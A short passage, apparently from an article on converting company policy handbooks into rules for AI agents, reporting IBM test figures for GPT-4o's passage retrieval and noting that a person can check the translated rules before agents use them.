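Long handbooks are harder to translate. In the IBM tests, GPT-4o found 77% of the relevant passages on average, although the airline policy is short. When Zwerdling and colleagues added irrelevant policies, a combined score for finding the right passages and avoiding wrong ones fell from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73. But a company has to translate its handbook only when the rules change, and a person can correct the result before any agent uses it. An agent that works from the text alone has to interpret the rules correctly in every session.
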